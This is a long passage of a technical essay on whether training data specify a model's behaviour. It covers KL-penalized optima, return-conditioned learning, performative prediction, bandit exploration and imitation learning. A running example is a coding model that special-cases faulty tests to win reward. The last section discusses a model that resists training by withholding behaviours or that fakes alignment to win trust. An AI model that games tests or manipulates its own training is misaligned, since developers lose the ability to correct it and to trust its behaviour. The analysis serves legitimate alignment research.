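This account supports the view that data specify behaviour, since every change to the policy is ordinary supervised learning. But the data here also result from the optimization, so what the supervised learner imitates depends on the whole process that generates the data.

### Asking for a high return

A developer can avoid selecting data by changing the labels. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that a robot that misses its goal has still shown how to reach the place where it ended up. If the developer relabels the failed attempt with that place as its goal, it becomes a correct example.

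Return-conditioned learning applies this trick to rewards. The developer starts with a collection of trajectories and labels each with its return, the total reward it earned. A network then learns by maximum likelihood to predict the recorded action from the situation and the return. After training, the developer gives the network a high return as input. Training generates no new trajectories, so the dataset stays fixed, as in supervised fine-tuning.

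*RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with a plain two-layer network on standard collections of recorded behaviour from simulated robots. The scores below are averages over three walking and running robots, on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. The scores for conservative Q-learning, a method that estimates the future reward of each action, come from Emmons and colleagues' rerun.

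| Source of the recorded data | Plain imitation | Return-conditioned | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and mediocre policies mixed | 71.7 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Mediocre policy | 56.9 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| Training history of a mediocre policy | 26.9 | 57.4 | 77.1 |
| Random policy | 2.9 | 3.8 | 10.1 |

When the data included expert runs, the return-conditioned network matched the more complicated method. On random data it did hardly better than plain imitation, although Q-learning did poorly there too.

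Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, explain why the quality of the data matters so much. Let b(a | s) be the probability that the policy behind the recordings took action a in situation s. With unlimited data, a network asked for the return g learns the policy

π(a | s, g) = b(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

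where P(g | s, a) is the probability of ending with return g after taking that action. This is Bayes' rule. The learned policy is the recorded policy, reweighted towards actions that tended to precede the requested return, so if hardly any recorded attempt earned a high return, the network has little to learn from when the developer asks for one.

In one of their examples, a deterministic task, the number of recordings needed to learn the right first action grows as 10 to the power of half the task's length, so a 20-step task needs about ten billion recordings. Randomness causes a different problem. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, another gives 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and the recorded policy chose each half the time. A network asked for a return of 1 always chooses the second action, because only that action ever gave 1, and its average reward is 0.1.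 Ordinary text generation avoids this problem because adding a token to a text has a predictable result, but an agent that browses the web or calls other programs can't count on predictable results.

The weakness on random data comes partly from the label. Emmons and colleagues trained networks on random behaviour labelled with the places reached rather than the rewards earned. The networks reached 62% of requested goals on average, compared with 58% for an earlier method that collected its own new data. Results ranged from 15% for turning a valve with a robotic claw to 96% for opening a door.

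With a return-conditioned model, the specification includes the return that the developer requests after training, as well as the scored data. A coding model trained this way on the first 1,000 attempts solves the task when the developer asks for a return of 0.8, but special-cases every time when the developer asks for 1.0, because every recorded 1.0 belongs to a special-cased program. Choosing the return isn't simple. On data from one walking robot, Emmons and colleagues found that a request for 100 produced a score of 70 and a request for 110 produced 105, apparently because the network could imitate only one of the two groups of runs in the data.

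### The optimum under a KL penalty

Developers of language models usually have a starting policy worth preserving. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximizing reward alone would destroy it, because the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or split it among outputs that tie. This would happen even if the reward function captured human preferences perfectly. In practice, the resulting text is repetitive and less fluent.

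The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from its starting point. Write p₀ for the starting policy, p for the trained one and r(y) for the reward of an output y. Training then maximizes

(average of r(y) under p) − β × KL(p‖p₀),

where β sets the price of departing from p₀. One can find the best p exactly. Define

p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

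r(y) = β [log p*(y) − log p₀(y) + log Z].

Substituting this for r(y) in the objective makes the terms in log p₀ cancel, which leaves

β log Z − β × KL(p‖p*).

The term β log Z does not depend on p, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best policy is p*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof along these lines, although the result is much older. Training under the penalty therefore amounts to fitting the model to the target distribution p*, which is the starting policy with each output's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled.

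For the coding model, the odds of special-casing against solving the task are

(0.01 / 0.60) × exp((1.0 − 0.8)/β).

The starting odds are 1 to 60. At β = 0.1, the exponential is e² ≈ 7.4, which raises the odds to about 0.12 to 1. At β = 0.02, it is e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, which raises them to about 367 to 1. The same formula applies to giving up.

| | Solves the task | Special-cases the tests | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
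| Starting policy | 60% | 1% | 39% |
| β = 1 | 76% | 1.6% | 22% |
| β = 0.1 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| β = 0.02 | 0.3% | 99.7% | almost never |

The last three rows have the same starting policy, tasks and reward function, including the same faulty tests, and special-casing earns 0.2 more reward in each. Yet the trained model usually solves the task at β = 0.1 and almost never does at β = 0.02. The two behaviours are equally common at a β of about 0.049. The starting policy also matters. If it special-cased one program in a million, the optimum at β = 0.02 would contain about 3.5% special-casing instead of 99.7%.

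Korbak and colleagues interpret p* as the result of Bayesian inference, which revises probabilities in light of evidence. The starting policy is the prior, the probabilities before the evidence, and exp(r/β) measures how strongly the reward counts in favour of each output. Suppose we learn only that an attempt was "a success", which has probability exp((r − 1)/β). (Subtracting 1, the highest reward, keeps the probability from exceeding 1 and changes only Z.) At β = 0.1 a special-cased program is certain to count as a success, while an honest solution has a 13.5% chance. Bayes' rule then turns the special-cased programs' prior odds of 1 to 60 into the 11% in the table.

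*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a report on the alignment of predictive models, takes up the same idea. It says that a strong penalty makes the update to the pretrained model modest, while a weak one amounts to treating the reward as close to established truth. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Reinforcement Learning via Supervised Learning* (Piché, Pardinas and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes methods such as return-conditioned learning as fitting a distribution to the recorded behaviour and then tilting it exponentially.

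This is about the strongest support the data-as-specification view could get, because the developer could reach p* without any reinforcement learning. The developer would draw attempts from the starting policy, keep each with probability exp((r − 1)/β), and fine-tune on the rest. At β = 0.1, 100,000 attempts would leave about 8,120 honest solutions, 1,000 special-cased programs and two abandoned attempts. A model that fitted these examples would special-case 11% of the time. The developer could delete the special-cased programs before training, as with a set of purchased solutions. On hard tasks, where good attempts are very rare, filtering by reward would discard too many attempts to be practical.

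Even so, p₀, r and β determine the proportions in that dataset. Korbak and colleagues see it as an advantage that their account separates defining the target distribution from approximating it, so that training can fail by aiming at the wrong distribution or by missing the right one. This partly resembles the split between outer and inner alignment, which the data-as-specification view was meant to remove. The resemblance is only partial because a model can match p* on the training tasks and still behave unexpectedly on others.

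Real runs may also not reach the endpoint the formula describes, because a network may be unable to represent p* and developers stop training early. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in training, such as reward growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on choosing settings. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from its starting point.

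Repeating Eysenbach and colleagues' two steps k times gives a distribution proportional to p₀(y) × R(y)ᵏ, if each supervised step fits perfectly. This is the formula for p* with log R as the reward and 1/k as β, so more rounds have the same effect as a weaker penalty. This suggests why stopping early can stand in for a penalty.

Some developers now leave the penalty out. In the lecture *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, Lambert reports that GLM-5 and the recent Kimi models used none in reinforcement learning. He and his collaborators tried a small penalty when training an agent to operate a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. Without the penalty, there is no p* that balances reward against the starting policy, and the amount of special-casing in the final model depends on when the developer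 stops training.

### Where the equivalence ends

The weighted supervised step matches the policy gradient only at the parameters that produced the attempts. The step changes the policy, so the old batch no longer represents what the policy does. If the engineer kept training on the 1,000 weighted programs until the loss stopped falling, the model would settle at 2% special-casing. The reinforcement learning loop would instead draw a new batch containing 2% special-cased programs and weight it again, and after twenty such rounds special-casing would make up more than half of the programs. Eysenbach and colleagues note that this kind of repeated supervised learning may be less stable than supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

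A developer could store every scored batch and replay the updates in their original order to get the same final model. In that sense a finished run has a dataset. But this policy produced the dataset, so it would be off-policy data for a different starting model. It also contains nothing about behaviours that the policy never sampled.

Sampling from the model itself affects the kind of solution training finds. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes KL(data‖model), so it penalizes the model for giving low probability to anything in the dataset. Training under a KL penalty minimizes KL(model‖p*), which penalizes the model only for outputs it produces. Lambert reports research by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who found that on-policy training tends to reach solutions close to the starting policy and so forgets less of what the model could do before, although this objective might be expected to concentrate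 the model on a few good answers and make it forget everything else. He also describes a navigation experiment by Chu and colleagues, who trained models on directions such as north and east and tested them on left and right. Accuracy on the changed task rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after supervised fine-tuning.

Negative weights have no clear meaning in a dataset. An example can appear three times, or count for half, but it can't appear −0.49 times. Adding a constant to all the weights can remove the negative ones without changing the average gradient. Negative weights cause a problem when one trains for long on the same batch, because the loss on a negatively weighted example has no minimum. The learner can keep lowering it by pushing the example's probability towards zero.

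When an update makes an abandoned attempt less likely, other outputs must also become more likely. The negative weight does not determine which, and they may include outputs that nobody has scored. Even good work can receive negative weights, as the seven honest solutions did in the earlier GRPO example. It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Lambert cites an experiment in which removing the negative updates made no discernible difference to how much a model forgot, and the use of the model's own samples explained the whole advantage over supervised fine-tuning. Because the experiment measured forgetting, it leaves open how negative updates affect behaviours such as special-casing.

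Value-based methods depart further from supervised learning. Q-learning, the method in the Cliff Walking example, trains a function Q(s, a) to estimate the total reward that will follow action a in situation s. The training looks like ordinary regression, with a label for each recorded step:

label = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the next situation, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a factor of at most 1 that discounts later rewards. The environment supplies r, but the learner computes the rest from its own current estimates. If a step earns no reward and the learner estimates the next situation's value as 8 when it is really 5, then with γ = 1 the learner trains on the label 8, which no one wrote and which doesn't appear in the scored data. The error can then spread to the situations that lead to the overestimated one.

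These methods can learn from any recorded experience, including bad experience, but Eysenbach and colleagues warn that they may diverge or settle on poor solutions. Conservative Q-learning has a published score of about 51 on a set of maze tasks, but Emmons and colleagues got 11 when they ran it themselves.

Value-based methods can learn routes that nobody took, because their labels combine information from different attempts. Suppose every recorded trip from A reaches a junction and turns the wrong way, while every recorded trip from B reaches the same junction and turns the right way. Q-learning learns from B's trips that the junction is valuable, so it directs an agent starting at A through the junction to the goal. Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that return-conditioned learning can't do this in general, even with unlimited data, because it uses only the total return of each complete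 trip. Two algorithms can therefore learn different behaviour from the same scored data, so the data specify a policy only together with the algorithm.

### Learning from the same preferences in two ways

For language models, there is a case in which theory predicts that reinforcement learning should gain nothing over supervised learning, and yet it does. Developers often ask people to compare two answers to the same prompt. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

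1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r measures the quality of each answer. The developer can use the comparisons offline, by adjusting the policy directly until preferred answers are more probable than rejected ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best-known method of this kind. Or the developer can work online, first training a reward model on the comparisons and then using it to score new answers from the policy.

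Swamy and colleagues asked what the longer route could add. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, so its scores on the policy's new answers add no information about human preferences. They proved that both routes have the same optimum under ideal conditions, chiefly that the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of functions.

This follows from the formula for p*. In offline training, the log-probability of an answer serves as its reward. Suppose the reward model that best fits the comparisons is r(y) = log π(y) for some policy π. Running reinforcement learning with β = 1 and a starting policy that treats all answers as equally likely then gives an optimum proportional to exp(log π(y)) = π(y), the same policy that maximum likelihood would have found directly.

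They then trained small language models to summarize online posts and tried to keep everything else the same. Both routes used the same human comparisons, the same starting model, the same loss function and the same settings. In the online version, the current policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and training used the best and the worst as a pair. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones. The later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives these win rates:

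| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO on the human comparisons | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Online training, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online training, starting from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

A second pass of DPO raised the smaller model only to 52.2%, so extra training steps don't account for the difference. The number of on-policy samples also seemed to matter little, since the results hardly improved when Swamy and colleagues nearly tripled the number of prompts for online training.

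They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. They give the example of a maze, where a learner can come to recognize a good route just by seeing some that reach the goal without passing through walls, but must know the right direction at every point to walk one. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so the reward model can learn a simple standard of quality from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best by some simple standard, whereas DPO has to search among all policies.

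If this is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as generating. When the task was to write two-word summaries, the win rates were 21.9% offline and 23.2% online. When the reward was the overlap between the summary and a hidden reference text, a judge would have needed to know the reference, and could then have copied it. Online training brought no improvement there either. A reward model much smaller than the policy also selected summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, as one would expect if judging is easier than generating.

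The evidence comes from one main task and models that are small by current standards, and Swamy and colleagues say they can't conclusively rule out other explanations. If their explanation is right, the same recorded preferences lead to different policies because the two routes generalize from them differently. This is compatible with the view that the data is the specification, provided the specification includes the learner's preference for simple solutions, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues proposed. The reward model is a supervised model that scores new answers by generalizing from human comparisons. Unit tests are different because a programmer writes the scoring rule directly.

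With enough comparisons, the advantage of online training should vanish, because the data would determine the right answer in every situation and a good judge would add no information. Swamy and colleagues found that the advantage stayed at 10 to 12 points as they trained on smaller and smaller fractions of their dataset. They concluded that eliminating it for summarization would probably take far more comparisons than they had.

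## Theory: exploration, feedback loops and training runs with more than one possible end

Each reinforcement learning update is supervised learning on weighted attempts, but the next attempts come from the policy that the update has just changed. Models that only make predictions can also affect their own data. A bank may judge a loan applicant likely to default and so charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on data that the model has influenced.

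### Stable models and optimal models

Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ), so retraining on that data returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average loss when each is evaluated on the data that its own use produces.

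Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias responds to the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where ε measures the influence of the forecast. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose, with invented values, that μ = 0.2, ε = 0.25 and X = +1. The stable model then forecasts heads with probability of about 0.77, which matches the true probability, while the optimal model forecasts 0.9 and the true probability is 0.8.

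| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | Actual chance of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to tosses made before any forecast | 0.200 | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 0.267 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.400 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model forecasts 90% for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, yet it has the smallest error, because its exaggerated forecasts make the coin more predictable. Retraining can't produce this model, because exaggeration adds error on any fixed collection of tosses.

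Retraining does find the stable model if the data respond weakly enough. Let the sensitivity ε be the furthest that the data distribution can move when the parameters move by one unit. Let γ be a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards, and β an upper limit on how fast its slope changes. If

ε < γ / β,

there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the coin example the distance shrinks by a factor of four each time. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, 0.25 and 0.2625, closing in on 0.267.

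When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is stable. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a real example of such a sudden jump, in which schools give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff. They prove that a developer can still reach stability by picking at random among the models that training passed through. This works however the data respond to the model, provided that the learning algorithm's average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the alternating example, gradient descent with small steps produces forecasts just above and just below 1/2, and picking at random among those models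 is nearly stable.

A stable model need not be a good one. Perdomo and colleagues show that if the loss is L-Lipschitz in the data, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, but this bound on parameter distance doesn't rank the models. In an example from *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods that seek stable points converge to the model with the highest loss on its own data.

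Perdomo and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning is a case of performative prediction, because the policy determines which situations and actions the data contain. The policy gradient has an advantage over plain retraining because it, Σ ∇P(τ) R(τ), consists entirely of the effect of the parameters on the data. With unlimited attempts, it points towards a policy that does better on the data it generates, which is the standard for optimality.

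The gradient leaves out how the world outside the attempt reacts. If customers stop checking a coding model's programs once they trust it, the same behaviour may earn different rewards next month. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) covers this case and proves that retraining with a regularization term converges to a stable policy if the rewards and the environment change smoothly with the policy. However, *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such a policy can be suboptimal, because each round of retraining treats the environment as fixed.

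The coding model shows that stability can mean little when a policy learns from its own output. When policies learn by imitating their attempts in proportion to the rewards, a policy that always solves the task is stable, because its data contain only honest solutions, but so is a policy that always special-cases the tests. If the developer leaves out the rewards, every policy is stable, because it already fits its own output perfectly.

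Training a model on a finite sample of its own output doesn't even preserve the model. A behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand is missing from a sample of 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. A model that fits such a sample exactly stops producing the behaviour and can't recover it from later samples of its own output. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reviews research suggesting that repeated training on generated text can degrade language models in roughly this way, and that mixing in real data can prevent it.

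### Options that never enter the data

A policy that always solves the task generates no data showing that special-casing would score higher. The simplest mathematical model of this problem is the two-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown average payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option it chose.

Suppose option A pays 1 with probability 0.9 and option B pays 1 with probability 0.1. A greedy learner tries each once, then always picks the option with the higher average so far. There is a 1% chance that A pays nothing on its trial while B pays 1, and in that case the learner picks B forever. A's average stays at 0 because, as *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (2026) explains, an option's score doesn't change while the learner isn't selecting it. B's average falls towards 0.1 but can never reach 0, since B has paid once.

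This is a stable point in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues. B is the best choice according to all the data the learner has, and choosing B produces only more data about B. After a million rounds the learner knows B's payoff very precisely but still has only one misleading observation of A. Another agent that learned from this record instead of collecting its own data would know just as little about A.

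The example is extreme, but a greedy learner can also get stuck when the options are close. In an exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), the reader proves that after a fixed number of initial trials, the chance of never trying the better option again is at least proportional to the gap between the two. Generalizing from one option to another doesn't remove the problem. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) analyses cases in which unlucky early payoffs fit a wrong theory of all the options, under which an inferior option, the decoy, looks best. The decoy's real payoffs agree with the theory, so the learner never gets evidence against the theory.

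Exploration, meaning trying actions that the policy doesn't currently favour, is the usual remedy. Sometimes a learner explores enough without being made to. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that with many options and a fairly short run, greedy learning can beat an algorithm that explores deliberately. There are many ways to write a correct program, so a coding model that misses one of them will probably find another that is nearly as good. This is less helpful to a developer who wants to know whether the model will find one particular trick.

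Language models also aren't greedy during training, since they sample their actions at random. Whether such a learner eventually escapes from a poor option depends on how quickly the probability of the alternatives falls. Suppose that at step t the better option has probability 1/t. The chance that it hasn't come up by step T is then

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T,

which goes to zero. If the probability falls as 1/t² instead, the corresponding product never drops below one half, so there is a 50% chance that the learner never tries the option at all.

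Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, prove that plain policy-gradient updates can't reduce an option's probability faster than in proportion to 1/t, so the learner tries every option infinitely often and converges to the best one. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the convergence result to any constant learning rate. However, these theorems guarantee convergence only given unlimited time. If the better option's probability is 1/t at step t, a learner that has gone a million steps without trying it has an even chance of going another million.

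Other update rules do commit too early. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that with some of them, the learner can by chance sample an inferior option so many times in a row that it never samples the others again. An older rule, which raises an option's probability by a fixed fraction after each success, can also end at the wrong option. According to *When can the two-armed bandit algorithm be trusted?*, the chance of this goes to zero as the fraction shrinks.

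The baseline affects what the learner does after a particular batch, even though it doesn't change the average gradient. If the baseline is low, almost every reward is above it, so the update strengthens whatever the policy happened to try. If it is high, almost every reward is below it, and the update pushes the policy towards something else. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) calls the first kind of behaviour committal. In its three-option example, repeated runs of one variant of the policy gradient end at different policies, some of them inferior. Two developers with the same tasks, rewards and average update can therefore have different chances of ending at the best policy if their baselines differ.

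### One set-up, several datasets

Chance can have a large effect even when every setting is the same. Suppose the coding model starts out special-casing one program in a million, and an update computed from unlimited attempts would double the odds of special-casing. Special-casing would then make up about half of all attempts after 20 updates and about two-thirds after 21. Someone who reasons from the average update would expect a model that special-cases most of the time.

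A real run has a limited number of attempts, say 1,000 per update, or 21,000 in all. If the probability of special-casing stays at one in a million until the first example appears, the chance that at least one appears is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^21,000 ≈ 2.1%.

About 98% of runs therefore contain no special-cased program. In each of the other runs, the first such program makes up a thousandth of its batch, a thousand times the rate at which the policy produces such programs, and training begins to make them more likely. The average over many runs describes neither kind of run. If the scored data are the specification, the two kinds of run have different specifications because of random sampling.

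These odds depend mostly on the batch size, which hardly anyone would regard as part of the specification. With the same tasks, rewards and starting policy, increasing the batch from 1,000 attempts per update to 100,000 raises the chance of seeing a special-cased program within 21 updates from 2.1% to about 88%. Repeating the smaller run doesn't reveal much, since ten repetitions have an 81% chance of producing no special-cased program. The optimum under a KL penalty is the same for both batch sizes, but it describes where the policy would end up if training found everything there was to find.

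The calculation assumes that updates on other attempts do not change the probability of special-casing. That would be true if the policy were a table with a separate entry for each behaviour, but in a neural network different behaviours share parameters. A model might first learn a milder and more common shortcut, such as hard-coding one awkward case, which would make it more likely to special-case everything. It might also become less likely to do so as it gets better at solving the tasks. The 2% therefore illustrates how much chance can matter, but the figure for a real model could be much higher or lower.

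### How imitation errors build up

Demonstrations don't give a learner practice in the situations it reaches by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this matters more as tasks get longer.

Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε at each step, as measured in situations that the expert reached. One mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where the demonstrations offer no guidance, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. In a task of T steps, a first mistake at step t can thus spoil T − t + 1 steps. Adding these up gives

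ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = ε × T(T + 1)/2,

so the expected number of mistakes can grow with the square of T. Ross and colleagues state the limit as T²ε and note that some problems do show growth of this order.

A model's errors can build up when it runs on its own output. For example, a model that should write a row of zeros may have learned to do so by copying the previous symbol. In training the previous symbol is always correct, and the model miscopies one time in a thousand. When it runs by itself, it keeps copying a wrong symbol until a second mistake happens to reverse it. A formula by Kääriäinen, quoted by Ross and colleagues, gives about 4.7 wrong symbols in a row of 100 and 17.7 in a row of 200, whereas the training error rate alone would give 0.1 and 0.2.

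Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects data from the learner's own situations.

1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recording.
2. The learner performs the task, and the expert states the right action for every situation that the learner reached.
3. The developer adds these examples to all the earlier ones and retrains the learner on the whole collection.
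4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for a number of rounds that grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task.

If the learner's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If one wrong action ruins the task, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than for plain imitation. The error rate may also be higher, since the learner has to handle a wider range of situations. In tests on two video games, DAgger did better than earlier methods.

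In a DAgger dataset, the expert decides what is right in each situation, but the learner's behaviour determines which situations the expert judges. This seems good for the data-as-specification view, because a fixed set of perfect demonstrations doesn't show the learner how to recover from its own mistakes, and the learner's attempts reveal which instructions are missing. On-policy reinforcement learning also collects situations this way, but if the learner never tries the right action, it can't learn from the score what that action was.

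### Learners that change their own inputs

The optimal forecaster of the biased coin reduces its error by making the coin easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that a news recommender can similarly raise its accuracy by predicting clicks better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. The developer presumably wants only the first, but either one raises the accuracy figure.

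"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. It calls an incentive hidden from a learner if pursuing it would improve the learner's performance but the learner wouldn't learn to do so. To find out when such incentives stay hidden, the paper uses small tests in which a learner can gain by giving up something now to make its future inputs more favourable. In the reinforcement learning test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

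| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only the current reward, so a learner that behaves as intended should defect.

Simple learners nearly always passed. Population-based training, in which an outer loop regularly replaces the worst learners in a group with copies of the best, often produced cooperation. The outer loop selects learners partly for rewards that came from their earlier moves. The reward table was unchanged, and each learner was as short-sighted as before.

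Q-learning without any outer loop also failed the test in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. If the agent saw all four cells of the table equally often, defection would look better by 1/2 on average. But the agent usually repeats its previous move, so it mostly sees the 0 for repeated cooperation and the −1/2 for repeated defection. The data are accurate but misleading, because the agent's own behavior determines how often each cell appears.

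Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners among several copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits another. This worked in the small tests but not in a simulated news service. They conclude from such results that "performance metrics are incomplete specifications", since the choice of learning algorithm also influences how a learner achieves its goals. This is a problem for the idea that a developer could determine the specification from the tasks and rewards alone.

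The agents in these tests are tiny, and the policy in the prisoner's dilemma has a single parameter. But a company runs a similar outer loop if it trains several versions of a chatbot, releases them, and continues from the one with the best user ratings. That loop could select for changes in users that no individual update rewards.

### Where Aligned-PAC learning puts the learner's influence

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call their framework and its family of requirements Aligned-PAC learning. It extends PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard mathematical account of how a learner can do well on a distribution after seeing a sample of it. PAC learning usually assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, which on-policy training seems to violate.

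They deal with this by treating the model's attempts as part of the loss instead of the distribution, which for reinforcement learning covers only the tasks. The loss of model h on task x is the average negative reward over the attempts that h would make at x. The coding tasks stay the same whatever the model does, and each candidate model's expected loss is computed from its own attempts at them. Minimizing this loss means looking for the optimal model in Perdomo and colleagues' sense. The framework covers the learner's influence on its data as long as that influence ends with the attempt.

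Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's analysis doesn't cover cases where one task influences the next. The learner may choose which requirement to sample, but each example has to be a fresh draw from a fixed distribution. This assumption fails when customers bring harder problems to a model that solved the easy ones, or when a training program generates new tasks from the model's latest failures. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge that task generators that adapt to the learner would need an analysis beyond their assumptions.

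Their training method also assumes that exploration has succeeded, because it relies on an optimizer that always returns a model whose weighted loss is close to the lowest possible. In the example with 21 updates, about 98% of runs never discover special-casing, the highest-scoring behaviour. An optimizer that reliably came within less than 0.2 of the best reward would have to find it, although the developer would rather the model never did. A second requirement, such as correct output on inputs outside the supplied tests, would then have to rule out special-casing.

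The results on testing a finished model are much less sensitive to these problems. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua fix the model before evaluation, then draw fresh requirements and fresh examples, so their guarantee holds for any model, however it was produced. By their formula, 120 requirements with 35 examples each are enough to catch, with 95% probability, a model that misses more than 5% of requirements by a margin above 0.1 (losses run from 0 to 1). Since the model is fixed, the data its use would generate are fixed too, at least if people respond to it stably. The argument should therefore carry over to performative settings if testers can sample those data, though that may require releasing the model first.

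The certificate covers only the model that was tested, not other models trained with the same set-up. If 2% of runs lead to special-casing, passing the test in one run is little evidence about the next. A developer who uses the results to choose between models or to continue training also needs new tests afterwards, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out. Otherwise the evaluation becomes another outer loop that selects for whatever happens to pass.

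### A learner that anticipates its training

Unlike Krueger and colleagues' agents, a capable enough language model might know that it is in training, predict how the reward will change it, and choose its behaviour accordingly.

The closest worked-out theory concerns people who respond to an algorithm. In strategic classification, which Perdomo and colleagues treat as a special case of performative prediction, loan applicants know how the bank's model scores them. Before applying, each of them replaces their true features x with the features x′ that maximize

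u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x),

where u is the benefit of a good score from the model with parameters θ, and c is the cost of the change. Someone might close a few credit lines, for instance. In Perdomo and colleagues' simulation this leaves the applicant exactly as likely to default as before. The bank's records are still accurate, but a low number of credit lines no longer means what it used to mean.

If a language model anticipates its training, the developer is like the bank and the model is like the applicants. The model's attempts show what it judged best to do given the consequences it expected from being scored. The scored data still change the parameters and the rewards still reflect the developer's preferences, but the attempts become poor evidence of what the model would do when it expects neither a reward nor an update.

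The model could, for example, avoid a behaviour that training would strengthen. Suppose it "prefers" honest solutions and foresees that a single special-cased program would start to change that. It could keep such programs out of its attempts, so the reward function would never score one. A larger batch, which made the missing behaviour much more likely to appear in the one-in-a-million example, doesn't help if the model is leaving the behaviour out on purpose. A model could also protect a habit that the developer wants to train away, by never trying the better alternative.

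This strategy is hard to sustain because it gives up reward. The model samples its tokens at random, so it will occasionally slip, and each slip that scores well makes the next one more likely. A policy that resists training therefore has to be extraordinarily consistent to survive a long run. A model that gives developers exactly what they reward, while planning to act differently later, loses no reward. Its slips would lower its score, so training would strengthen the pretence. Shah's programmer AI, which writes useful pull requests to win trust, is an example.

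A defender of the data-as-specification view can reply that the anticipation must come from somewhere, most likely from pretraining text about how developers train models, in which case it is generalization from data like everything else. This may well be right about the causes, but the developer who assembled that text wasn't trying to tell the model how to behave under training, and we could no longer work out what had been specified from the reinforcement learning data alone.

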